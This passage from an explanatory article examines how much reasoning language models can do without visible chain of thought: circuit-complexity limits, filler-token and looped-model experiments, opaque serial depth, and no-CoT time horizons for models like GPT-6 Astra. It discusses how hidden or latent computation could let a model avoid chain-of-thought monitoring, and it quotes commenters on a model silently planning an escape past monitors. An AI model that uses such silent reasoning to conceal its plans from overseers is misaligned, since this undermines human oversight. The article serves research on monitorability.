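| TC0 | The same, plus gates that test whether most of their inputs are 1 | Counting, multiplying, sorting |
| NC1 | AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs, depth proportional to log *n* | The final order of the cups |
| P | Any computation that takes polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

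Each class contains the ones above it. A forward pass is in TC0 because it has a fixed number of layers, and TC0 circuits can compute each layer's sums, products and averages in fixed depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, write CoT(*t*(*n*)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with *t*(*n*) written steps. Their general result places this class between two older ones:

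TIME(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ CoT(*t*(*n*)) ⊆ SPACE(*t*(*n*) + log *n*)

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, can solve in about *t*(*n*) steps, and the right side is the set it can solve with about *t*(*n*) + log *n* cells of memory.

For the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate the machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on its tape and the direction it moved. On the next pass, the transformer uses attention to add up the moves, which gives the machine's position, and then to retrieve the last symbol written there. The right side holds because a computer can simulate the transformer by storing the written tokens and using a little working memory for each pass, which it can wipe before the next.

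The power of written steps then depends on how their number grows:

- **None:** the transformer stays within TC0, as Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier.
- **Proportional to log *n*:** it stays within L, the class of problems that need only log *n* memory. L contains NC1 and lies within P.
- **Proportional to *n*:** it can recognise every regular language, meaning any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can check. This includes following the cups.
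- **Polynomial in *n*:** it can solve exactly the problems in P.

Li and colleagues prove a tighter limit for a logarithmic number of tokens, showing that their version of the transformer can still only solve problems in TC0. If a model writes six yes-or-no tokens, only 64 different texts are possible. A circuit can try all 64 at once and keep the one the model would have written. The number of possible texts grows only polynomially when the number of tokens is logarithmic, so the circuit stays small enough. With one token per swap, the number of texts grows exponentially and the circuit would be too large.

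They also show that, for longer chains, a transformer with *T* written steps can reproduce any circuit of *T* gates, whatever its depth, by writing the value of one gate at a time. To compute each gate, the model uses attention to fetch the gate's two input values, which may be far back in the text.

Li and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if circuits of fixed depth cannot solve it for every input. Their central example is the cups puzzle with arbitrary rearrangements in place of swaps. The change makes little difference, since any rearrangement of five cups takes at most four swaps. David Barrington proved in 1986 that this puzzle is as hard as any problem in NC1, because a simple circuit can recode any NC1 problem as a list of rearrangements. A fixed-depth solution for the puzzle would therefore give one for every problem in NC1.

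When Li and colleagues trained transformers on the puzzle without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing among five positions. With written steps, even networks with few layers solved it. To test whether the steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, the researchers trained another group with the intermediate orders as extra targets but didn't let it write them down, and that group still failed.

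These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will produce them. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly modified transformer for the left side of their result, and Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length.

### Which results depend on unproved conjectures

Both limits on transformers, TC0 without writing and L with a logarithmic number of steps, are proved. So are the constructions that use longer chains. What nobody has proved is that some of the classes in these results really differ:

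- The claim that no forward pass of fixed depth can solve the cups for every length requires TC0 ≠ NC1.
- The claim that a logarithmic number of steps cannot find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets requires L ≠ NL, where NL is the class for which that problem is hardest.
- The claim that so few steps cannot solve systems of linear equations requires L ≠ P.

He and colleagues listed whether TC0 equals NC1 as an open question in September 2026. The other two conjectures had been open for decades when Merrill and Sabharwal relied on them. Most specialists expect all three to hold. If TC0 equaled NC1, fixed-depth circuits for the cups problem would exist, but they might be far too large for any real model to contain. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an overview from August 2026, reports that essentially all known results still put transformers without a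 chain of thought inside TC0.

One version of the result does not depend on a conjecture. The TC0 limit assumes that the numbers inside the network have more digits (higher precision) for longer inputs, enough to count positions. If the precision is fixed, as in real hardware, Li and colleagues show that a forward pass falls into the smaller class AC0. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, for long strings, whereas a transformer that writes a running tally can. This limit applies only with fixed precision, because with growing precision a TC0 circuit can count the ones. Pan and colleagues' example of parity as a problem that a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve is therefore correct only with fixed precision.

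These are all worst-case results. A circuit counts as failing if it gets a single input wrong, so a model could be right on nearly every list of swaps without contradicting them. He et al. therefore study how often a fixed-depth circuit can be right on random lists. They show that for their 60-order puzzle, no such circuit can beat guessing by a noticeable margin as the lists get longer, assuming a slightly stronger form of TC0 ≠ NC1.

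The proof works by disguising hard lists as random ones. Between every two neighbouring items, you insert a random rearrangement followed by its reverse, then merge each with the item next to it. The list now looks completely random, but you can still easily convert its final order into that of the original list. If a circuit beat guessing on random lists, you could run it on many disguised copies of any hard list and work out the answer from the pattern of its outputs.

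### The experiment with meaningless dots

If writing helps, part of the benefit could come from the extra passes rather than the words. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* by replacing the chain of thought with a row of dots. They trained a small four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The items were short strings of digits, and the model had to add each digit position separately and ignore carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three items add up to zero, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which becomes 0 without the carry.

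The model solved the task perfectly with dots between the list and the answer. Without them, it did poorly on the longer lists, even after five times as much training. In a simpler task, a model had to undo a code that came at the end of the input and then match pairs. With filler, it reached 94% accuracy.

The dots gave the network extra positions for computation. The example list has six pairs of items, and the activations at each dot can hold the sum of one pair. The next layer can then compute, at each dot, whether some third item brings that sum to zero. At the answer position, the network then detects whether there was a match at any dot. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the results at the others, so the procedure takes a few layers however many pairs there are.

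This is why filler cannot replace written results on the cups. A model that writes 64 dots gains 64 positions, but because every token is a dot, the tokens carry no result back to the bottom layer. The positions could hold the 32 combinations of the first round, but each further round would still use at least one layer. A polynomial number of filler tokens widens the equivalent circuit but leaves its depth fixed, so the model stays inside TC0. When He and colleagues replaced the written orders of their trained models with filler, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, which is chance.

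The model also had difficulty learning to use the dots. Pfau and colleagues had to mix in training examples with all the pair sums written out in a fixed order, which showed the model a procedure it could run in parallel. Examples in which each step depended on earlier findings, as in most human reasoning, were not enough. Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, two commercial models of the time, did no better on ordinary benchmarks when given filler.

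More recent models do gain something from added dots. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the open model DeepSeek V3 went from 61% to 70% on a two-step task about the positions of letters when dots followed the question. Dots placed before the question had no effect, as one would expect if the model uses the dots to work on the question. Any other text, including sensible sentences about something else, could also give the model extra token positions to compute in, so an overseer who reads a chain of thought may miss work the model did in parallel.

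### More depth without readable text

Looped models add depth by reusing their layers. If *L*<sub>loop</sub> layers run *T* times and *L*<sub>fixed</sub> layers run once, the effective depth is

*L*<sub>fixed</sub> + *T* × *L*<sub>loop</sub>

according to Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. Their example, the open model Ouro-2.6B, has 48 layers and runs all of them four times, for an effective depth of 192.

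In latent reasoning, the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token. Meta's COCONUT uses the last layer's output as the next input to the first layer, so each latent step adds a full pass through the model, just as a written token does. A vector can also hold much more information than a token. In principle, a vector large enough to hold 32 rearrangements could pass on the results of a whole round of the parallel method. A model could then solve the 64 swaps in 6 latent steps without writing any text for an overseer to read.

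Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, measured how well such steps can replace layers. Their models already passed internal vectors from one token to the next, and the researchers added a single latent "thought" between each pair of words. This gave the 16-layer model 67% of the improvement in text prediction that doubling its layers would have brought, and the 20-layer model 81%, with about half the parameters of the deeper models.

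In theory, loops or latent steps can take a model beyond TC0 only if their number grows with the input. As He and colleagues point out, running a fixed-depth network four times gives another fixed-depth network. But real tasks have a finite length, and a model with 192 effective layers may be able to finish internally a computation that a 48-layer model has to write down.

### Measuring opaque serial depth

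New designs make it unclear what counts as a layer, so the number of layers is an ambiguous figure for developers to report. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't depend on counting layers. It représents the system's whole computation as a circuit and marks the points where the contents are readable, such as written tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that passes through no readable point, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the same computation.

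Finding the shallowest circuit is impractical, so researchers calculate an upper limit on depth from the network's design. Most of the depth comes from adding long lists of numbers. A circuit can add them in pairs, as the helpers did with the swaps, so adding 4,096 numbers takes 12 steps. For Google's Gemma 3 models, this method gives an upper limit of 4,490 for the smallest version in the study and 11,662 for the largest. These figures count elementary operations, and a single step of reasoning takes many of them, so a depth of 4,490 doesn't mean the model can follow 4,490 swaps.

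Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600. Doubling the length of the text adds only 100. Doubling the layers doubles the depth, and so does running them all twice. With 1,000 latent steps in a row, the depth would be 8.6 million.

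No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that doubling it with a looped design would equal years of ordinary growth. OpenAI has not published the depth of GPT-6 Astra, but Pachocki has said that its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Astra could still be much deeper than the models between the two, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think it could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

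Some designs could allow much greater opaque depth. A model normally stores each layer's activations separately, so a layer at a later position reads only what the same layer stored at earlier positions. Sheffield and colleagues warn about a looped variant that shares this store between loops. An early loop could then read what a late loop had produced at the previous token, and the opaque depth would grow with every token, even while the model wrote normal text. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis, memory that holds activations across conversations would remove any limit on opaque depth based on network size and text length.

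A model's measured depth depends heavily on which intermediate states count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and revises them over several rounds, also passes vectors between rounds. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma model if those vectors count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable.

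Sheffield and colleagues try to settle such cases with rules that a developer can apply before training. A token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people can understand, if the developer has added no new kinds of output, and if nothing has forced the model to treat its tokens as a code for something else. DiffusionGemma has a high depth under these rules, but a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as readable. The measure shows how much a model could compute between tokens, so an overseer needs separate evidence that the tokens make sense.

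Sheffield and colleagues' definition can also overstate depth. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores unusually high because it contains a long sequence of operations that each take very little compute, which Sheffield and colleagues regard as a flaw in the definition.

### Which tasks need written steps

The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they don't give a number of swaps, or of any other kind of step, beyond which a particular model must write out intermediate steps. For lists of exactly 64 swaps, a fixed-depth circuit certainly exists, since a huge table of answers would work, and the theory cannot rule out that a model has learned something more compact.

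Everyday tasks are even harder to classify. The cups puzzle has exact rules and no shortcuts, but someone who asks for a diagnosis or some code usually accepts a good approximation, and the model may have memorised much of the work. People could reasonably disagree about how many dependent steps it takes to find a bug.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that, if standard conjectures hold, shallow circuits cannot solve some general planning problems. This suggests that a model would struggle to do much planning within one forward pass, which supports the hope that elaborate sabotage would show up in its written reasoning. But the result concerns the hardest cases of a very general problem, and a particular harmful plan may be short or familiar. To deliberately leave a known type of security hole in a program, a model needs to recognise the opportunity and choose the worse of two lines. No one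 has proved that this takes more depth than a forward pass provides.

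## How much current models solve without writing

Researchers can measure a particular model's limit on ordinary tasks by making the model answer at once and checking how its accuracy falls as the questions get harder. Circuit theory doesn't show where that limit lies. Gilbert's reminder experiments include the same measurement for people, in the rounds where participants must rely on memory.

### Measuring silent ability in minutes

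To put sums, puzzles and code on one scale, researchers grade each task by the time a skilled person needs for it. A model's no-CoT time horizon is the task length at which half of its immediate answers are right. Researchers estimate it by fitting a falling S-shaped curve to results from many tasks, after correcting for lucky guesses:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*s*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *s* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of one half. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, so a model with a 20-minute horizon may still answer in a second or two.

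Memorized answers can inflate a model's score. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Greenblatt first tried three well-known sources of competition math problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80–90% of the problems right without writing out any working. It did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. A model that was calculating should do worse on harder problems, so Greenblatt concluded that Opus 4.5 had seen the answers in training. Greenblatt then assembled a less familiar set of problems.

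Hidden reasoning is another risk, because many models write a private trace before the visible reply, and an instruction to answer immediately may not stop them. With Anthropic's models, Greenblatt could write the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model had to continue with the number. Other developers don't allow this, so for their models Greenblatt put the word at the end of the question. Researchers can also check how many reasoning tokens the developer's system reports. A count of zero rules out hidden text but not extra loops through the layers.

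The human times are often estimates too. Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American school competition. If those estimates are all too high, every model's horizon is too long, but the ranking of the models stays the same.

### Competition problems answered at once

Greenblatt's new set has 907 problems, mostly from American middle-school competitions and lesser-known Hungarian ones. Opus 4.5 got 45% of them right without writing any working. When the prompt repeated the question five times, it got 51% right, and it solved about half of the problems that would take a student three to four minutes. It correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (8).

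Meaningless filler helped as much as repeating the question. Opus 4.5 also reached 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question, and about the same with rows of dots or scrambled Latin. Filler gives the network more positions to compute in. Repeating the question does too, and it also lets the network process the opening words again after reading the whole question. Greenblatt estimates that repetition lengthens the time horizon of models that can use it by a factor of about 1.3.

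The gains were larger in pure arithmetic, on generated expressions with five to seven operations, but they varied a lot between models:

| Model | Question once | Question ten times | Question once, then counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 60% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 68% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 14% | 14% |

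Repetition helped Gemini 3 Pro more than any other model in the table, but filler lowered its score by 21 points, so testing with only one prompt format can give a badly wrong estimate of what a model can do. DeepSeek V3 gained nothing here, although dots helped it on the letter-position task in *Reading Between the Dots*. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and the results don't show whether the extra positions help with other tasks.

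Greenblatt's description of the effect as a very basic form of metacognition seems too strong, because a network that has learned to use any available positions would show the same gain without judging its own ability. The experiment also gave every question the same amount of filler, so the model never had to determine whether it needed more.

### GPT-6 Astra

Less than a year later, immediate answers had become much better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reported looped design has raised security concerns. The researchers used 37 sets of tasks that they had already given to GPT-5.5, and told Astra to produce the final answer as its very first token. The system reported no hidden reasoning tokens. These are some of the results:

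| Task, answered at once | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | 1% | 55% |
| Predicting the results of test cases | 54% | 98% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 64% | 89% |
| KenKen (number-grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The chained lookups are the clearest test of serial depth, since they work like the Dallas and Austin question with more links. Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. It was poor at Sudoku and KenKen, where a solver usually has to try a number, follow the consequences and go back if it doesn't work.

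The researchers could hardly fit the curve for Astra, because it scored at least 98% on ten of the sets and the collection has few tasks long enough for it to fail. A direct fit puts the horizon at 2.5 hours, with no upper limit on the uncertainty range. The researchers therefore added ten hypothetical sets, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. When they instead removed the sets on which Astra's results barely varied, they got 9 minutes. Overall, they judge that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

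A reader of the post objected that nothing in the data justifies the imaginary failures. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles, so it would be surprising if it could do 32 hours of work in one go. This reply is convincing for 32-hour tasks but less so for two-hour tasks, because their fitted curve (*h* = 18.7 minutes, *s* = 0.55) gives Astra about a 26% chance on a two-hour task, where they assumed zero. If the ten imaginary sets start at 32 hours instead of two, the median estimate rises from 21 minutes to 36 minutes. Across all the variations they tried, the median ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

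The uncertainty for GPT-5.5 is also wide, from under a minute to about an hour, so the two horizons alone don't prove that Astra is better. The raw scores are better evidence. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and its average score was 19.5 points higher. Astra had a different instruction, designed to bring out immediate answers, but a change of wording is unlikely to account for a rise from 1% to 55%.

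A second group, AISI, measured a similar jump in its December study *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which tested how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve with no written steps. Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The best model AISI had tested before solved problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

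Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who tested Astra predicted that silent horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that they would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra was probably already near 30 minutes by September.

Filler still helps at this level. Astra's accuracy on competition problems rose from 77% to about 89% when the numbers up to 500 followed each problem. But on a set of numerical-answer questions about strategic scheming, even ten filler numbers lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

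The 50% horizon overstates what Astra can do reliably. The task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is only about 1.5 minutes, and this estimate hardly depends on the imaginary tasks (without them it is 1 minute). Astra's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, partly because how long a task takes people is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a network. Among the task sets where the researchers could fit a separate horizon, Astra's ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen to more than two hours for detecting sabotage in a record of another model's actions.

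### Better text prediction and silent reasoning

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which developers then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Perplexity measures how well the base model predicts text it hasn't seen before. If *p* is the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, then

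perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were picking at random among four tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

Better prediction could plausibly improve silent reasoning, because writers leave out steps. When a web page goes straight from "17 × 24" to "408", a base model can predict the answer well only if it has memorized 408 or calculates it before the next token. Pretraining therefore rewards silent calculation wherever the text skips the working. But it also rewards knowledge of facts, style and grammar, so perplexity could fall without much change in reasoning.

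OpenAI's November study of the model lifecycle examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect monitorability. It used two stand-ins for monitorability, a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its control over what goes into its chain of thought. Lower perplexity and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect, but takes the results together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

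Twelve days later, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for perplexity as a shared measure of progress that AI developers could use in setting safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). He also released OpenAI's figures for 13 base models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* analysed these figures for the evaluation organisation METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14%.

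At the new rate, models improve as much in seven months as they did in the previous four years. That is close to how far Astra exceeded expectations. By September, it had probably reached a silent horizon that researchers expected around the end of the decade. We would expect this match if better prediction improves silent reasoning. But Astra reportedly also has a new architecture, and we can't tell from one model how much of the gain came from prediction and how much from the architecture.

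draganover's December post on LessWrong collects the evidence for a general link. It reports that base-model perplexity correlates strongly with how well the finished models do without a chain of thought, and infers that better prediction makes models harder to monitor. Architectural changes can add to the effect. The post also calls on all the leading developers to publish how their perplexities relate to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has.

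The inference has two steps, and the first is more secure. OpenAI's study treats pretraining as a separate influence, and the need to predict skipped steps is a possible mechanism. A correlation between models can mislead on its own, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer, and developers may have changed other parts of their training. Greater depth probably isn't the main explanation for ordinary models, whose opaque serial depth has grown slowly. In He and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-32B almost always failed a puzzle that an eight-layer network could learn, so training can improve silent reasoning a great deal before the number of layers becomes the limit.

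Perplexity is only part of what makes a model capable. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compares open-weight reasoning models on a general index of capability. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models (range 35% to 75%). Much of the progress therefore came from later training or from more computation when the model answers. The index doesn't measure immediate answers separately, so it doesn't show whether silent reasoning also improves at fixed perplexity. If silent reasoning does improve, a limit on perplexity would slow the loss of visible reasoning but not stop it. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to leading companies' closed models.

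The second step, from silent ability to poorer monitoring, assumes that models will use the ability. A model that can solve a four-minute problem silently may still write out the working, in which case the overseer loses nothing on that problem. But the overseer can no longer rely on the model having to write it out. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the writing has changed from a necessity to a propensity, which later training could weaken. Better prediction therefore reduces the need for visible reasoning on any given task, but doesn't necessarily reduce the total amount of reasoning in the text, because developers may also use the better model for harder tasks, which need more writing.

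### Longer tasks still need writing

Written reasoning improves accuracy far more than filler does. On the same competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% without working, 51% with filler, and 91% when Greenblatt let it use 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Some of the remaining mistakes may be errors in the answer key.

A comparison of the two horizons should therefore use their ratio. Suppose a model with Astra's silent ability does a job that takes a skilled person ten hours. If it could work silently for 20 minutes at a time, it would need at least 30 stretches and would have to write something down after each one. But it fails about half the time at that length, so it would almost never complete 30 stretches in a row. Even if each stretch succeeded 98% of the time, the whole job would succeed only about 55% of the time. To finish long jobs, the model has to work in much shorter silent stretches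 or write enough to catch its mistakes. The four-in-five horizon of about 1.5 minutes is therefore a better guide to long tasks than the usual 20-minute figure, though it is still too long.

This arithmetic is less reassuring when a harmful thought only has to succeed once. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* pointed out that a person can consider whether to escape, and which harmless-looking action to try first, in a few minutes. A model on a long task gets many chances to do this. Another commenter thought 15 to 60 minutes was too little to plan a real escape past competent monitors, but found the trend very worrying.

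Whether models need more or fewer written steps on their hardest tasks over time depends on which grows faster, the longest task they can do with writing or the longest they can do without it. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, the length without writing grew by a factor of between 5 and 13, using the researchers' likely range for Astra and their central figure for GPT-5.5. The length with writing would have to grow by the same factor for the ratio to stay the same. If it grew less, even the hardest tasks now need fewer written steps than before. Reinforcement learning can increase the length with writing without any improvement in the base model, by teaching a model to check its work and recover from errors. Ivanov's result fits this, because all the models in it are reasoning models and they kept improving at fixed perplexity.

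People with better memories tend to make fewer notes, but the link is loose. It was weak in the letter task, and in the word-pair game a good part of it was due to what people believed about their memories. How much a model writes may depend just as loosely on what it can solve without writing.

The break-even formula from the reminders task allows a rough comparison of how much people and models depend on external help. A lower figure means more dependence. The figure was about 6.2 for Boldt and colleagues' 600 people and about 5 (10 × 0.45 ÷ 0.91) for Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's problems, so the model depended on writing a little more than those people depended on reminders. The tasks are very different, and harder problems would lower the model's figure. Repeating the question five times adds no readable reasoning steps but raises the model's figure to 5.7.

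An adult's memory is also fairly stable, so someone who needed paper for eight letters last year will probably need it this year. But Astra, released within months of GPT-5.5, can immediately answer many questions for which GPT-5.5 needed written steps. Overseers therefore have to test every release to know which tasks still require written steps.

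## What makes a model write more or less

A model that can solve a problem internally may still write out its working, so the amount it writes depends on more than ability. People take more notes when they have more to remember and fewer when writing them is laborious, and their confidence and habits also matter. Researchers have tested a rough equivalent of each influence in models, often because generating text costs money and developers want models to write less.

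### Which tasks gain from written steps

Before reasoning models, users had to ask for a chain of thought, and many asked for one on every kind of question. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Each compared asking for step-by-step reasoning with asking for the answer alone. Written steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or following an algorithm), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with written steps and 56.1% without.

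Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional subjects, as much as 95% of the gain from written reasoning came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. They also separated planning, such as turning a story into equations, from execution, such as solving them. Writing helped mainly with execution, where each result feeds into the next.

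Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) divides the accuracy gained from reasoning by the factor by which the number of tokens grew. A gain of five points from using five times as many tokens scores 1. Competition mathematics and programming scored above 1 on average. Two sets of hard knowledge questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, scored poorly, partly because thinking for longer can't recover a fact the model never learned. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that extra reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of inferring what other people believe. Whether a task has steps that depend on earlier ones therefore seems to matter more than how hard it is.

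In *Boule or Baguette?*, a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) generated more than 23 million true or false statements in propositional logic, each with a proof. They trained some models to write the proof before the verdict and others to give the verdict immediately, then tested both on statements with longer proofs than any in training. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on sets with many varied statements and short proofs. They did worse, by as much as 50 percentage points, on sets with little variety and long proofs.

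This result is consistent with the theorems, in which a model has to write out long chains of steps, because a statement with a long proof can have an answer that is easy to find. In one of the two low-variety sets, the model only has to decide whether an expression occurs in a list, which attention can check directly. In the other, it has to decide whether some pigeons must share a hole when each may use only certain holes. Standard matching methods settle that quickly, but the logical proof can be exponentially long. The models that wrote proofs had to use the slower method, and some never reached a verdict. The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary of the work, adds that long traces dilute the information the model needs. Since the researchers supplied the proofs, the result shows the risk of imposing a long method on a model. A model trained by reinforcement learning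 might have found a shorter one.

### Does the length follow the difficulty?

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) describes a 2025 study by de Varda and others that compared how much the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 wrote with how long people spent on the same problems. The correlation averaged 0.57 within a task and was 0.97 across seven tasks. MIT News reported the result as a similar "cost of thinking" for models and people.

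Models may write more on harder problems because their training data pairs harder problems with longer solutions, as Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*. The correlation between difficulty and length doesn't show that a model needs the extra text. When the researchers varied how much the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote, from nothing to its highest setting, accuracy barely changed on five of six tasks. On a dozen sums, the model wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, while people took longer on the two-digit sums.

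Hu and Wang then ran two gpt-oss models on a larger set that included 168 sums. Longer traces went with slower human answers in every task and at every setting (correlations from 0.24 to 0.91). In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models used more tokens on the harder type of sum. Carrying slowed people down when the sum was in digits, but not reliably when it was in words, and the larger model's trace lengths showed the same pattern.

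Both results can be true because a model can learn in training to write more for harder kinds of problems, including problems it could have answered without writing. Similarly, the students in the letter task sometimes wrote down two-letter lists, though less often than long ones.

Models differ in how much they write on the hardest problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested three models on puzzles of increasing size. They wrote more as the puzzles grew, up to a point, and then wrote less, even though they were well below their length limit. *OckBench* (2025) covers nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models and found that they generally wrote more as problems got harder, and often wrote a lot on problems they almost never solved. This is closer to how the students behaved, who wrote most on the longest lists.

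### Putting a price on tokens

Suppose a model gets a type of question right 80% of the time when it answers at once, and 95% of the time after writing 400 tokens. If each token has a price, measured as a fraction of a correct answer, the model's expected score is

chance of being right − price × number of tokens

Writing 400 tokens of reasoning gains 0.15 of a correct answer, so it is worthwhile when the penalty per token is below 0.15 ÷ 400 = 0.000375. A penalty of 0.0002 per token adds up to 0.08, which is less than the gain, but a penalty of 0.0005 adds up to 0.20, which is more.

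The best amount of reasoning may be between none and the full 400 tokens. If the first 100 tokens raise accuracy from 80% to 90%, they are worth writing when the penalty per token is below 0.001. The other 300 add only five points, so they are worth writing only when the penalty is below about 0.00017. At a penalty of 0.0002, the model should write 100 tokens and stop.

Developers control the price, or something like it, in several ways. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, give examples of three:

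- **A length penalty** takes reward away for text during training. The open model Inkling trained with a cost per token that varied with a requested effort level. The developers of Kimi K3 penalized only attempts that exceeded a budget for the problem.
- **A token budget** limits the text when the model answers. Qwen3 enforces one by interrupting the reasoning.
- **An effort setting**, such as "low" or "high", selects among behaviours the model learned in training. In gpt-oss it is a keyword in the instructions.

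A length penalty can teach a model which steps to leave out, whereas a budget may cut it off in the middle of one.

Hu and Wang concluded that an effort setting works as a ceiling, because gpt-oss wrote about the same amount on arithmetic at every level. Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models and found something closer to a multiplier, with more text and more steps even on tasks that every level solved. The sums were probably too short to need a higher limit, and newer developers may also train the levels differently. A physical reasoning test in *CaveBench* (2026) shows how much the effect varies. Each of its 200 questions asks for a sequence of six events, and the table gives the average reasoning tokens and the share of final sequences that were fully correct:

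| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 472 tokens, 59.5% | 1,218 tokens, 67.0% | 3,287 tokens, 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,786 tokens, 15.5% | 5,280 tokens, 21.5% | 5,773 tokens, 8.0% |

For GPT-6.1 Sol, moving from the low to the medium setting yields about one more correct answer for every 10,000 extra tokens, and moving from medium to high yields about one more for every 33,000. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the high setting yields no additional correct answers.

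Stronger models often have less to gain from higher effort. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that, on questions about which sense of a word a sentence uses, the highest effort added 0.6 points for GPT-5.5, which was already at 95%, and more than seven points for the much weaker GPT-5 Nano.

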